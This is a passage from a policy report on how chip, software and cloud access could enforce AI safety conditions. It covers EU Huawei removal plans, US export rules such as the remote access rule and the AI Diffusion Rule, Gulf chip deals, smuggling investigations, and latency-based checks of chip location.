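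In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making removal compulsory through a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The Commission would first designate countries that posed a cybersecurity risk, then list suppliers linked to them. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months after the list was published to remove those suppliers' components from the most important parts of their networks. A supplier could ask for an exemption, but would need clear evidence that the designated country could not exert undue influence over it. The law firm CMS thinks few suppliers could meet this test. Huawei would find it much harder to meet than a requirement to fix faults in its software.

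The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) estimates that removal would cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years. The total of €10 billion to €13 billion is €23 to €29 per person in the EU. The Commission also expects investment in trusted suppliers to rise by up to €2 billion a year. Europe has two large suppliers of its own, Ericsson and Nokia, so operators can replace Huawei given time and money, but a country would find it much harder to replace Nvidia.

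The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that the plan could use up the money they need for 5G and 6G and disrupt their services. The Chinese state newspaper 科技日报 publicised their statement in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). Both the operators and the Chinese government have an interest in emphasising the costs, but the Commission's own estimate is also large. EU governments have since proposed a more flexible deadline that would take account of the security risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

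In January China's foreign ministry also threatened to take necessary measures to protect Chinese companies, as MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026) reports. At the end of November EU governments dropped the proposed power to designate whole countries, reportedly because they feared economic retaliation. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) reports that they could still ban equipment from individual companies, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) says that Huawei remains exposed to restrictions. The governments still have to agree the final law with the European Parliament, where the Dutch member Bart Groothuis has criticised the change as a loss of geopolitical influence.

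China got this concession without cutting off any supplies. It did not save Huawei's place in European networks, but it made governments less willing to name China as the problem. A coalition that used access to chips or markets to enforce AI safety rules would have to expect similar threats, and its members might weaken the rules before anyone had applied them.

An Estonian operator is challenging restrictions on its use of Huawei equipment at the EU's highest court, and the case could push governments back towards technical evidence. In March 2026 an adviser to the court, Advocate General Ćapeta, argued that a government should examine what each piece of equipment does, where it sits in the network and how much the service depends on it, and cannot rely on general suspicion of a country or supplier. If the court agrees, European governments will need inspectors even to justify a ban. Ćapeta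 also thought that an operator might deserve compensation if removing the equipment placed a disproportionate burden on it.

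## Software and cloud access

Telecom operators depend on their suppliers long after delivery, because the equipment needs updates. AI developers depend even more closely on cloud companies. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and can end the service within minutes. Software usually gives its supplier less control, because a company with a copy of a program can often keep running it after the supplier withdraws, and a determined rival can write another program that does the same job.

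### What it costs to leave CUDA

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could run such calculations on its graphics chips. CUDA includes a version of the C++ programming language, a compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines. One library multiplies the tables, and another passes results between chips so that thousands of them can work on the same model. Most AI researchers use PyTorch, a free toolkit that calls Nvidia's libraries for them, and never write CUDA code.

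Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA is CANN, and an adapter lets PyTorch send work to it instead. A developer with a standard model may have to change only a few lines of code. But leading developers write their own routines, called kernels, to get more out of each chip, and engineers have to rewrite these for Huawei's different processor design. They also have to check that the new chips give the same results, since small rounding differences can build up over weeks of training. During this work, the developer may be paying for two sets of chips and releasing its models later.

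In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working on Ascend for inference. The report attributed the failure to the software, unstable chips and slow connections between chips, so better code alone would not have solved the problem.

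Running a finished model is easier than training one, partly because an error spoils one answer instead of a month's training. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp that September, Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, supported it the same day.

Some developers have trained models on Chinese chips too. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers know those chips better than any customer does, so this is weak evidence of how hard it would be for others to switch to them. Zhipu's announcement in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware is better evidence, though an image generator is much smaller than a frontier language model.

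CUDA slows a move to Chinese chips more than it prevents one. Nobody could directly threaten to withhold it, because Nvidia gives it away and copies are everywhere. It helps the United States only by making developers reluctant to change chips, and a developer that has rewritten its kernels for Huawei has already done most of the work of switching. That work is also likely to get easier. Huawei said in August 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code, which would let outside programmers fix its faults, and AI coding tools are well suited to translating kernels because a computer can check the new version against the old one.

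### Six weeks without chip design software

Chip designers are more exposed than CUDA's users, because the suppliers of their design software charge for it and control access to it. An engineer describes in code what a chip should do, and design programs turn that description into logic gates, place and wire them, and check that signals arrive on time. The factory supplies its manufacturing rules in files written for particular programs, so a designer using an unapproved program may not find a factory to make the chip.

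In late May 2025 BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and the German company Siemens that they needed licences to supply chip-design software to China. By most estimates the three had more than 70% of the Chinese market for it. Synopsys stopped sales and services in China and took no new orders. In early July BIS withdrew the requirement as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to release more rare earths. Less than two weeks later, China's competition regulator approved Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, another American software company.

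Withholding the software more or less worked as a bargaining move, since the United States got at least part of the limited concession it asked for. But it had restricted jet engine parts and ethane at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed. China had its own means of pressure, and the deal mostly returned both sides to where they had been in the spring.

Chinese chip designers could draw the less encouraging lesson that their access to software tools does not depend on their own conduct. They lost the tools without warning and got them back for unrelated reasons. That October, President Trump threatened to control exports of "any and all critical software" to China, then dropped the threat within weeks.

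A sensible buyer would respond by using the American programs while it can, keeping old copies, and also paying for a Chinese alternative. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean have usable programs for some steps of chip design, but a designer needs a complete set that its factory accepts. Six weeks is too short to show how many customers changed supplier. The ban did have some lasting effect, as Synopsys told investors in September that the ban had disrupted new chip designs in China.

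### The November 2026 remote access rule

For years Chinese companies could legally rent abroad the same chips they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) explains that by June 2026 the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms could no longer freely buy advanced chips. They could still rent them, however. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that huge data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies.

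The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, closes most of the gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

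"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of computing power. To find a chip's TPP, regulators multiply the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

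That is close to the roughly 1,000 chips at which Trager and colleagues would require a data centre to have a licence. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, a data centre reaches the threshold at 333 chips.

Smaller rentals can still be useful. DeepSeek reported that training V3, its main model of late 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100. With 758 of these chips, the training would take about five months. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model of that size abroad without anyone needing a licence for the data centre, but the developer would fall well behind competitors with tens of thousands of chips.

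The rule treats linked data centres as one, so a customer can't escape the threshold just by dividing its rental between sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That definition should cover most large training runs, because their chips have to exchange results constantly. A company that only answers users' questions has less need to link its sites, so it could perhaps spread the work over several small ones. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

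The rule also covers chips already delivered. If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. Those that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions", which matters only to owners who want more chips. Morrison Foerster also thinks BIS makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

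A second part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence for chips that Microsoft could install in Malaysia without one. The United States also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which puts pressure on governments as well as companies.

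All of this restricts who may rent computing power. The rule sets no safety conditions, so a data centre needs the same licence whether its Chinese customer tests every model for dangerous abilities or none. BIS gives some reasons that safety researchers would recognise, including the risk that AI could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. But it responds by keeping computing power from companies in certain countries, whatever precautions they take. The rule also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of some model weights.

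BIS will consider applications case by case, so it could in principle license a data centre on condition that its Chinese customers test their models. One of the rule's exemptions still lets Chinese companies rent chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The same chips can train a language model, so a data centre that relies on this exemption needs to know enough about what its customers are doing to tell the two uses apart.

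Suppliers reacted more strongly than the rule required. Nvidia had previously refused to sell to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that, after November 19, some sellers told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues add that banks put loans on hold and that Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in South-East Asia they could not ship servers already on order. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the same analysts have tracked $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business since the rule.

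This caution could turn safety conditions into bans, because a seller that has to judge whether a Chinese customer tests its models properly might refuse the customer instead. Refusing costs sellers little while other buyers are waiting. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips came up for resale after the rule, many meant for data centres with Chinese customers, but the price of renting a B300 fell by only about 7% in a month.

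Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may start training their models at home and running them overseas. China has threatened countermeasures.

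### What cloud and model providers can check

A cloud company can enforce a rule either by checking who the customer is or by setting terms for what the customer does. The November rule relies mainly on checking who the customer is. It requires data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners, since a Chinese firm could otherwise rent through a company registered in Singapore.

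Identity checks are fairly cheap, but people can often evade them. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Renting a thousand chips for months is harder to hide than opening a chatbot account, so identity checks should work better for cloud computing than for hosted models.

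Terms of use can come closer to a safety condition. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry under terms that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's files. No government had ordered it to act, but it acted only after the press report, and the Guardian reported that the unit had by then moved the data elsewhere.

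The provider of a hosted model can see the questions and answers, so it can refuse a request for help with a weapon and close the account. A cloud company usually does not look inside its customers' programs, but it can estimate the size of a training run from its usage records. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks, but it left office without finishing the rule.

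Cloud companies could go further and ask any customer renting more than 10,000 chips to submit the results of dangerous-capability tests. They could refuse to renew the rental if the results never came, and the customer would find it hard to hide a training run of that size. Someone would still have to judge the quality of the tests. A cloud company would also be reluctant to impose this condition alone, because the customer could move to a competitor. Governments would probably have to impose it on all the large providers, including those outside the United States.

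### Cut-offs and Europe's response

A provider's power to end a service quickly worries even customers who have no dispute with it. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft acknowledged disconnecting the sanctioned official but said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

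In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and messaging for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, applying European sanctions that India had not adopted. Nayara, which said it had paid for the service, went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored access about a week after the cut-off. The case gives governments outside Europe reason to worry about foreign cloud services too.

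Neither case concerned AI safety, but both affect how a foreign government will view a safety condition that a cloud company enforces. Even if a test requirement looks harmless, accepting it would give a foreign provider, and whoever can give that provider orders, one more reason to switch off a service. The 18-day shutdown of two American AI models in June 2026 made this fear more concrete.

European governments have announced large investments to reduce their dependence. In February 2025 the European Commission launched a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, three-quarters of it from companies. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Later that year the Commission offered contracts worth up to €180 million over six years for cloud services that met its tests of independence from foreign control. The German retailer Schwarz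 Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is spending €11 billion on its own data centre.

American companies are competing for the same customers. Amazon has committed €7.8 billion to a separate European cloud in Germany, run by staff in the EU. The separate cloud may protect customers from some technical disruptions, but it doesn't determine which governments can give Amazon orders. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that the company could not guarantee that it would never hand over French data to the US government without French consent.

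Actual migration has been modest. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone further than most, moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to open-source software by October 2025. It estimated a one-off cost of €9 million for its wider move away from Microsoft and expected to save €15 million in licence fees in 2026. But email and word processing are easier to replace than a large computing service. In July 2025 Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm, estimated that European providers' share of their home cloud market had fallen from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and had barely changed since. It put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 70%.

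Europe's new data centres will do little to reduce its dependence on American chips. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that is among Europe's most powerful, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and the gigafactories will probably use American processors too. If European developers move from American clouds to European ones, the United States will still control their supply of new chips but will lose much of its ability to monitor how they use the chips they already have.

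A move to domestic cloud providers may matter less for safety in Europe than elsewhere. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. European cloud companies could help enforce those rules without any American threat. A country with no such law would be harder to hold to safety standards if it moved to its own cloud, because the supplier would lose its best means of checking compliance before the country had promised anything.

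## What AI chip exports have been conditioned on, and whether compliance can be checked

No American arrangement for exporting AI chips has published terms that require developers to test their models as EU law does. In seven arrangements since 2024, the United States has asked buyers to meet other conditions, such as guarding their chips, naming their customers, removing Chinese equipment and investing in America. Many of these buyers badly wanted the chips, so their responses are the best direct evidence of what a supplier can obtain by putting conditions on access.

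### Approved data centres

In October 2024 BIS began letting operators of foreign data centres apply once to become "validated end users", who could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS had run a similar scheme since 2007 for companies in China and India.

The new rule (Federal Register, 2024) required an applicant to list its current and potential customers, describe its physical and computer security, and explain how it would keep banned suppliers out of its data centre. The applicant's government had to give the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. American officials could visit the site. Every six months the operator had to report which chips it held, who its customers were and what they used the computing power for.

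That last duty would have given BIS much of the information that a safety regulator needs. BIS could have learned within months that a customer was training a very large model, and asked about testing. But the rule did not require anyone to test a model. Its preamble cited the risk that AI could make biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, and the rule addressed that risk by controlling who could use the chips.

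BIS could set different conditions for each applicant, so it could have added a safety test without writing a new rule. It expected only about ten applications. Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that BIS had named no approved data centres when the rule took effect.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a much more ambitious scheme that divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Most countries fell in between, and each could import computing power equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting several exceptions. One exception let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

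The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) let companies get far more chips if they became validated end users under stricter terms. A company from the middle group of countries could start with 633 million TPP in a given country (about 40,000 H100s) and reach 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. This gave data-centre companies in India or the Gulf a large incentive to meet the terms.

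In return, the company's data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. The company had to count its chips in every facility twice a year. It also had to cut ties with Chinese military bodies and stop depending on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies. Its government needed an agreement with the United States, and the company could lose its status if either side withdrew.

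Allied and American companies also faced limits. A validated company from an allied country could keep at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any single country outside the group. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

The rule also introduced the first US export controls on model weights. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless anyone could download the weights. A validated company needed permission from BIS to train a covered model outside the allied group, or for a customer based outside it. These restrictions on AI development depended on place and nationality, regardless of safety testing. A German company could train a covered model in Germany without testing it, but an Indian company would have needed permission to train one in India even if its tests were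 excellent.

One provision made validated companies responsible for ensuring that nobody used their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other activities that enable human rights abuses. This is a safety condition in the broad sense, since it governs deployment, but it does not address dangerous capabilities. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, another law firm's summary, describes the rule as giving access to those who accept "safety and security mitigations", but nearly all the mitigations in the rule itself concern theft, diversion and Chinese influence.

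The new rule required less than the old one in one respect, because operators no longer had to describe in their regular reports how customers were using the computing power. Operators only had to report their chips and, in some cases, list their customers.

BIS never found out whether companies would comply, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the rule. Companies had until May 15 to meet most of the requirements and until January 2026 to meet the strictest security standards.

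### The Gulf deals

Microsoft's agreement with G42 came before either rule. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company, and both companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about how they would handle AI technology. G42 agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and remove Chinese equipment. When the US government licensed chips for a Microsoft data centre in the Emirates later that year, it reportedly required Microsoft to keep out people working for Chinese organisations. In September 2025 Microsoft received licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

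Microsoft said the assurances covered the "responsible" development and deployment of AI as well as its security. The companies have not published the full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires G42 to test anything.

G42 has promised to test its models, but in a different setting. In May 2024, it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to assess their most powerful models for severe risks and to publish their methods. G42 published its framework in February 2025. It may have signed partly to look trustworthy to Washington. But the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the same commitments, and the United States still put it on the Entity List in January 2025, so the promise did little to protect Zhipu's access to chips.

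The Trump administration made its own deals with governments. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The Emirates agreed to align its national security rules with American ones, prevent the chips from being diverted, and invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates.

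Saudi Arabia reached a similar understanding that November, when its crown prince raised the country's planned investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion during a visit. That pledge covered much more than AI. Humain, the state-backed AI company, reportedly also promised not to buy equipment from Huawei.

The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. Releasing chips in batches lets a supplier keep its leverage, because a buyer that breaks its promises can lose the next batch. But other governments cannot learn what conduct is required if the terms are secret.

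### The H200 rule and Pax Silica

The January 2026 rule on H200s is the only one of these arrangements that offered advanced chips to China. Previously, BIS reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter makes a long list of certifications (Federal Register, 2026).

Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders. For any given chip, China can receive at most half as much computing power as US customers have already received. Chips must also be exported from the United States, even though Nvidia's are made in Taiwan, which lets the US government collect its 25% charge. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance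 thresholds at the same time.

Other certifications concern the Chinese buyer. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking customers, and must list remote users from China and seven other places. Military users must not have access.

If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on the weights of models trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop them from doing so with models trained on rented H200s, which would seriously limit how they release those models. However, the surrounding clauses are about keeping the technology from military and weapons programmes, and a developer could still release an untested model to the public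 through an app while keeping its weights private.

The rule requires independent tests only of the chips. Before each shipment, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter stated. A government could write a similar rule requiring independent laboratories to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Those results would be harder to trust than measurements of a chip's speed, which any competent laboratory can make, because a laboratory may miss a model's dangerous ability by not trying hard enough to find it.

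The State Department's Pax Silica initiative is a looser arrangement. Jacob Helberg launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and Qatar, the Emirates and India joined over the next two months. Members signed a non-binding declaration about securing supplies of minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure and protecting sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration sets no standards for building or testing AI and does not entitle members to a particular number of chips.

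Pax Silica shows that supplier countries and important buyers can form a club within months. O'Keefe and Belfield wanted such a club to agree on safety rules, but the members of this one formed it to secure supply, an interest they already shared.

### What the seven arrangements asked for

| Arrangement | Security conditions | Safety conditions | Political or commercial conditions | Acceptance and compliance |
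|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre programme, 2024 | Customer lists, site visits, half-yearly reports on use | None | Assurances from the host government; no banned suppliers | No approved data centres named at launch |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | FedRAMP High, chip counts, controls on weights | No tests; a duty to prevent human rights abuses | No dependence on Chinese AI chips; limits on computing abroad | Never enforced |
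| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Limits on who can use the chips | "Responsible" AI; details unpublished | Removal of Chinese equipment; use of Microsoft's cloud | Accepted; no public audit |
| Emirati deal, 2025 | Protection against diversion; reporting | None published | Matching investment in the United States | Accepted; licences issued in batches |
| Saudi deal, 2025 | Security and reporting | None published | Investment; reported promise to avoid Huawei | Accepted; licences issued in batches |
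| H200 rule, 2026 | Customer checks, lists of remote users, no military use | No model tests; limits on passing on weights | Priority for US customers; 25% charge | Few sales, so little evidence |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | Protection of sensitive technology | None | Cooperation on supply chains | Signed; not binding |

None of the seven is known to have required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities. Three included terms on how people develop, use or release AI. One of these was never enforced by BIS, the text of another is secret, and the third has hardly been tried because Chinese demand for the H200 has been weak.

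The United States hardly asked for safety conditions, so their scarcity is weak evidence that buyers would refuse them. The Gulf buyers accepted demands that were probably more expensive to meet than safety tests. G42 replaced equipment and gave up Chinese investments, and the Emirates promised to match its data-centre spending with spending in America. A buyer willing to accept those terms would probably also have agreed to test its largest models, particularly if it had already promised to do so in Seoul.

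The arrangements are stronger evidence of what the United States wants than of what buyers will accept. Two administrations with very different views on trade used chips mainly to obtain security and to keep China out, and the second also asked for money. Advocates of safety conditions would have to persuade the US government to seek them before they could find out whether buyers would agree.

### What reversals do to a buyer

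The AI Diffusion Rule was in an odd legal position for 18 months because BIS had rejected it in a press release, which cannot remove a regulation. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, and that the announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make "risk-based decisions for compliance", which in practice meant guessing how much of the rule still mattered.

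BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. BIS did not formally rescind the old scheme until November, in the same document as the new rule on remote access. It kept parts of the old scheme, including the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

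Under these changes, a data-centre company in Malaysia faced four sets of rules in less than two years. At the start of January 2025 it generally needed no licence to buy advanced chips. Later that month it came under a national limit, though it could order more if it met strict security requirements. From May the limit no longer affected it, and in November 2026 it needed a licence again.

Suppose the company had considered spending $20 million on better security in early 2025 to gain access to chips that would earn it $50 million. The investment pays if

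p × 50 > 20

where p is the chance that the rule lasts long enough for the company to earn the money back. The company should therefore invest only if p is above 40%. If earning the money back takes two years and the rule has a 60% chance of surviving each year, p is 36%, and the company does better to wait.

A reversal in either direction can waste the investment. If the United States bans sales to Malaysia, the company has paid for access it does not get. If it drops the conditions, competitors that spent nothing can buy the same chips. The company would still get some benefit from better security, because its data centre is harder to steal from, but it would get less from a safety team hired only to satisfy an export rule.

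Established partners have also had their terms changed. Samsung and SK Hynix had validated end-user status for their chip factories in China, which let them import American tools without individual licences. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year, without accusing either company of breaking its conditions. It later gave them annual approvals instead. Losing the status after years of following the rules gives a company good reason to doubt future offers.

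The case for flexibility is that under a fixed rule, every buyer knows the least it has to do. A government that negotiates case by case can demand more from buyers able to offer more, and can change its terms as chips improve or buyers misbehave. The Gulf deals offer some support for this view. The Diffusion Rule would have given Emirati companies a published route to hundreds of thousands of chips in return for better security. After dropping the rule, the Trump administration obtained both security promises and large investments.

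Yet flexible export conditions seem to suit some demands better than others. A buyer can pledge an investment or remove a rival's equipment fairly quickly, and the supplier can see the result before releasing the next batch of chips. Safe development requires a developer to train staff, build tests and use them on each new model for years. A developer will be reluctant to start if it expects the next administration to ask for something else.

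The United States could keep the conditions fixed and negotiate over the number of chips. A buyer would then know that its spending on security or testing would still count toward meeting the conditions in three years, and the United States could still approve more chips for governments it trusted. Congress could make the conditions harder to reverse by writing them into law, though a later Congress could repeal them.

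### Megaspeed and the limits of paperwork

Most of these arrangements rely on the buyer to declare who it is, where the chips will go and who will use them. The exporter keeps the documents. The system works if the buyer is honest or if someone checks the declarations.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, has become the best-known test of whether compliance can be checked. The US Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024 after the department's monitoring raised concerns, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations (EconoTimes, *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026). US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). But Bloomberg found that the company kept importing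 Nvidia chips on a large scale, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

The imports alone do not show that the chips later went to China, and the investigation may find that they did not. Even so, the case suggests that paper controls are weak. Nvidia's decision to stop selling applied only to its own sales, and many of its chips reach customers through server makers and distributors. At least two years passed between the first official concerns and the public confirmation of an inquiry in November 2026, about as long as a generation of AI chips remains the most advanced.

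The delay has also caused political trouble. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of the case, and The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) describes divisions within the Trump administration over the allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries are investigating and that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers. It also reports that the firm at the centre of the controversy has announced an audit of its inventory. If each smuggled server held the usual eight chips, the charges alone concern more than 7,000 chips.

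Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. SemiAnalysis's later estimate works out to about a million in total, though it uses a different method and covers a different period. The width of the CNAS range suggests that the exporting government has no reliable record of where its chips are.

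BIS has also had very few people to check compliance. CNAS noted that a single export control officer was responsible for South-East Asia and Australia. That officer could not have visited every large data centre in Malaysia, let alone asked what the centres' customers were training.

### What location checks could show

A location check tries to replace the buyer's declaration with a measurement. The chip holds a secret digital key. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

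maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 kilometres. It could be in Singapore or southern Malaysia, but not in Guangzhou. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. These figures assume fibre, and a radio link can be somewhat faster, so a careful verifier would allow a margin. A slow reply proves little on its own, because the network may be busy.

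The method can therefore show that a chip has not gone to China, but it cannot distinguish between neighboring buildings in Johor. It also depends on the key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could send valid responses from another location. And it does not identify remote users, so a chip in Johor gives the same response whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer is renting it.

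The AI Diffusion Rule called for some applicants to explain how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, and gave "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in.

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The Senate is considering whether to include the act, one of three chip-security bills, in its annual defence bill.

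The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly questioned whether the technology is ready, calling the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Foster is not a neutral source, since he wants the bill to pass, but the method looks feasible for new chips because it uses ordinary network timing and cryptography.

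A more serious weakness of the bill is that it lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals, inspections and company statements. Choosing company statements would add one more declaration to a system that already has too many. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would let a dishonest owner prepare. The bill would also do little about chips that buyers already have, unless the buyers move them again.

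### Inspections and workload attestation

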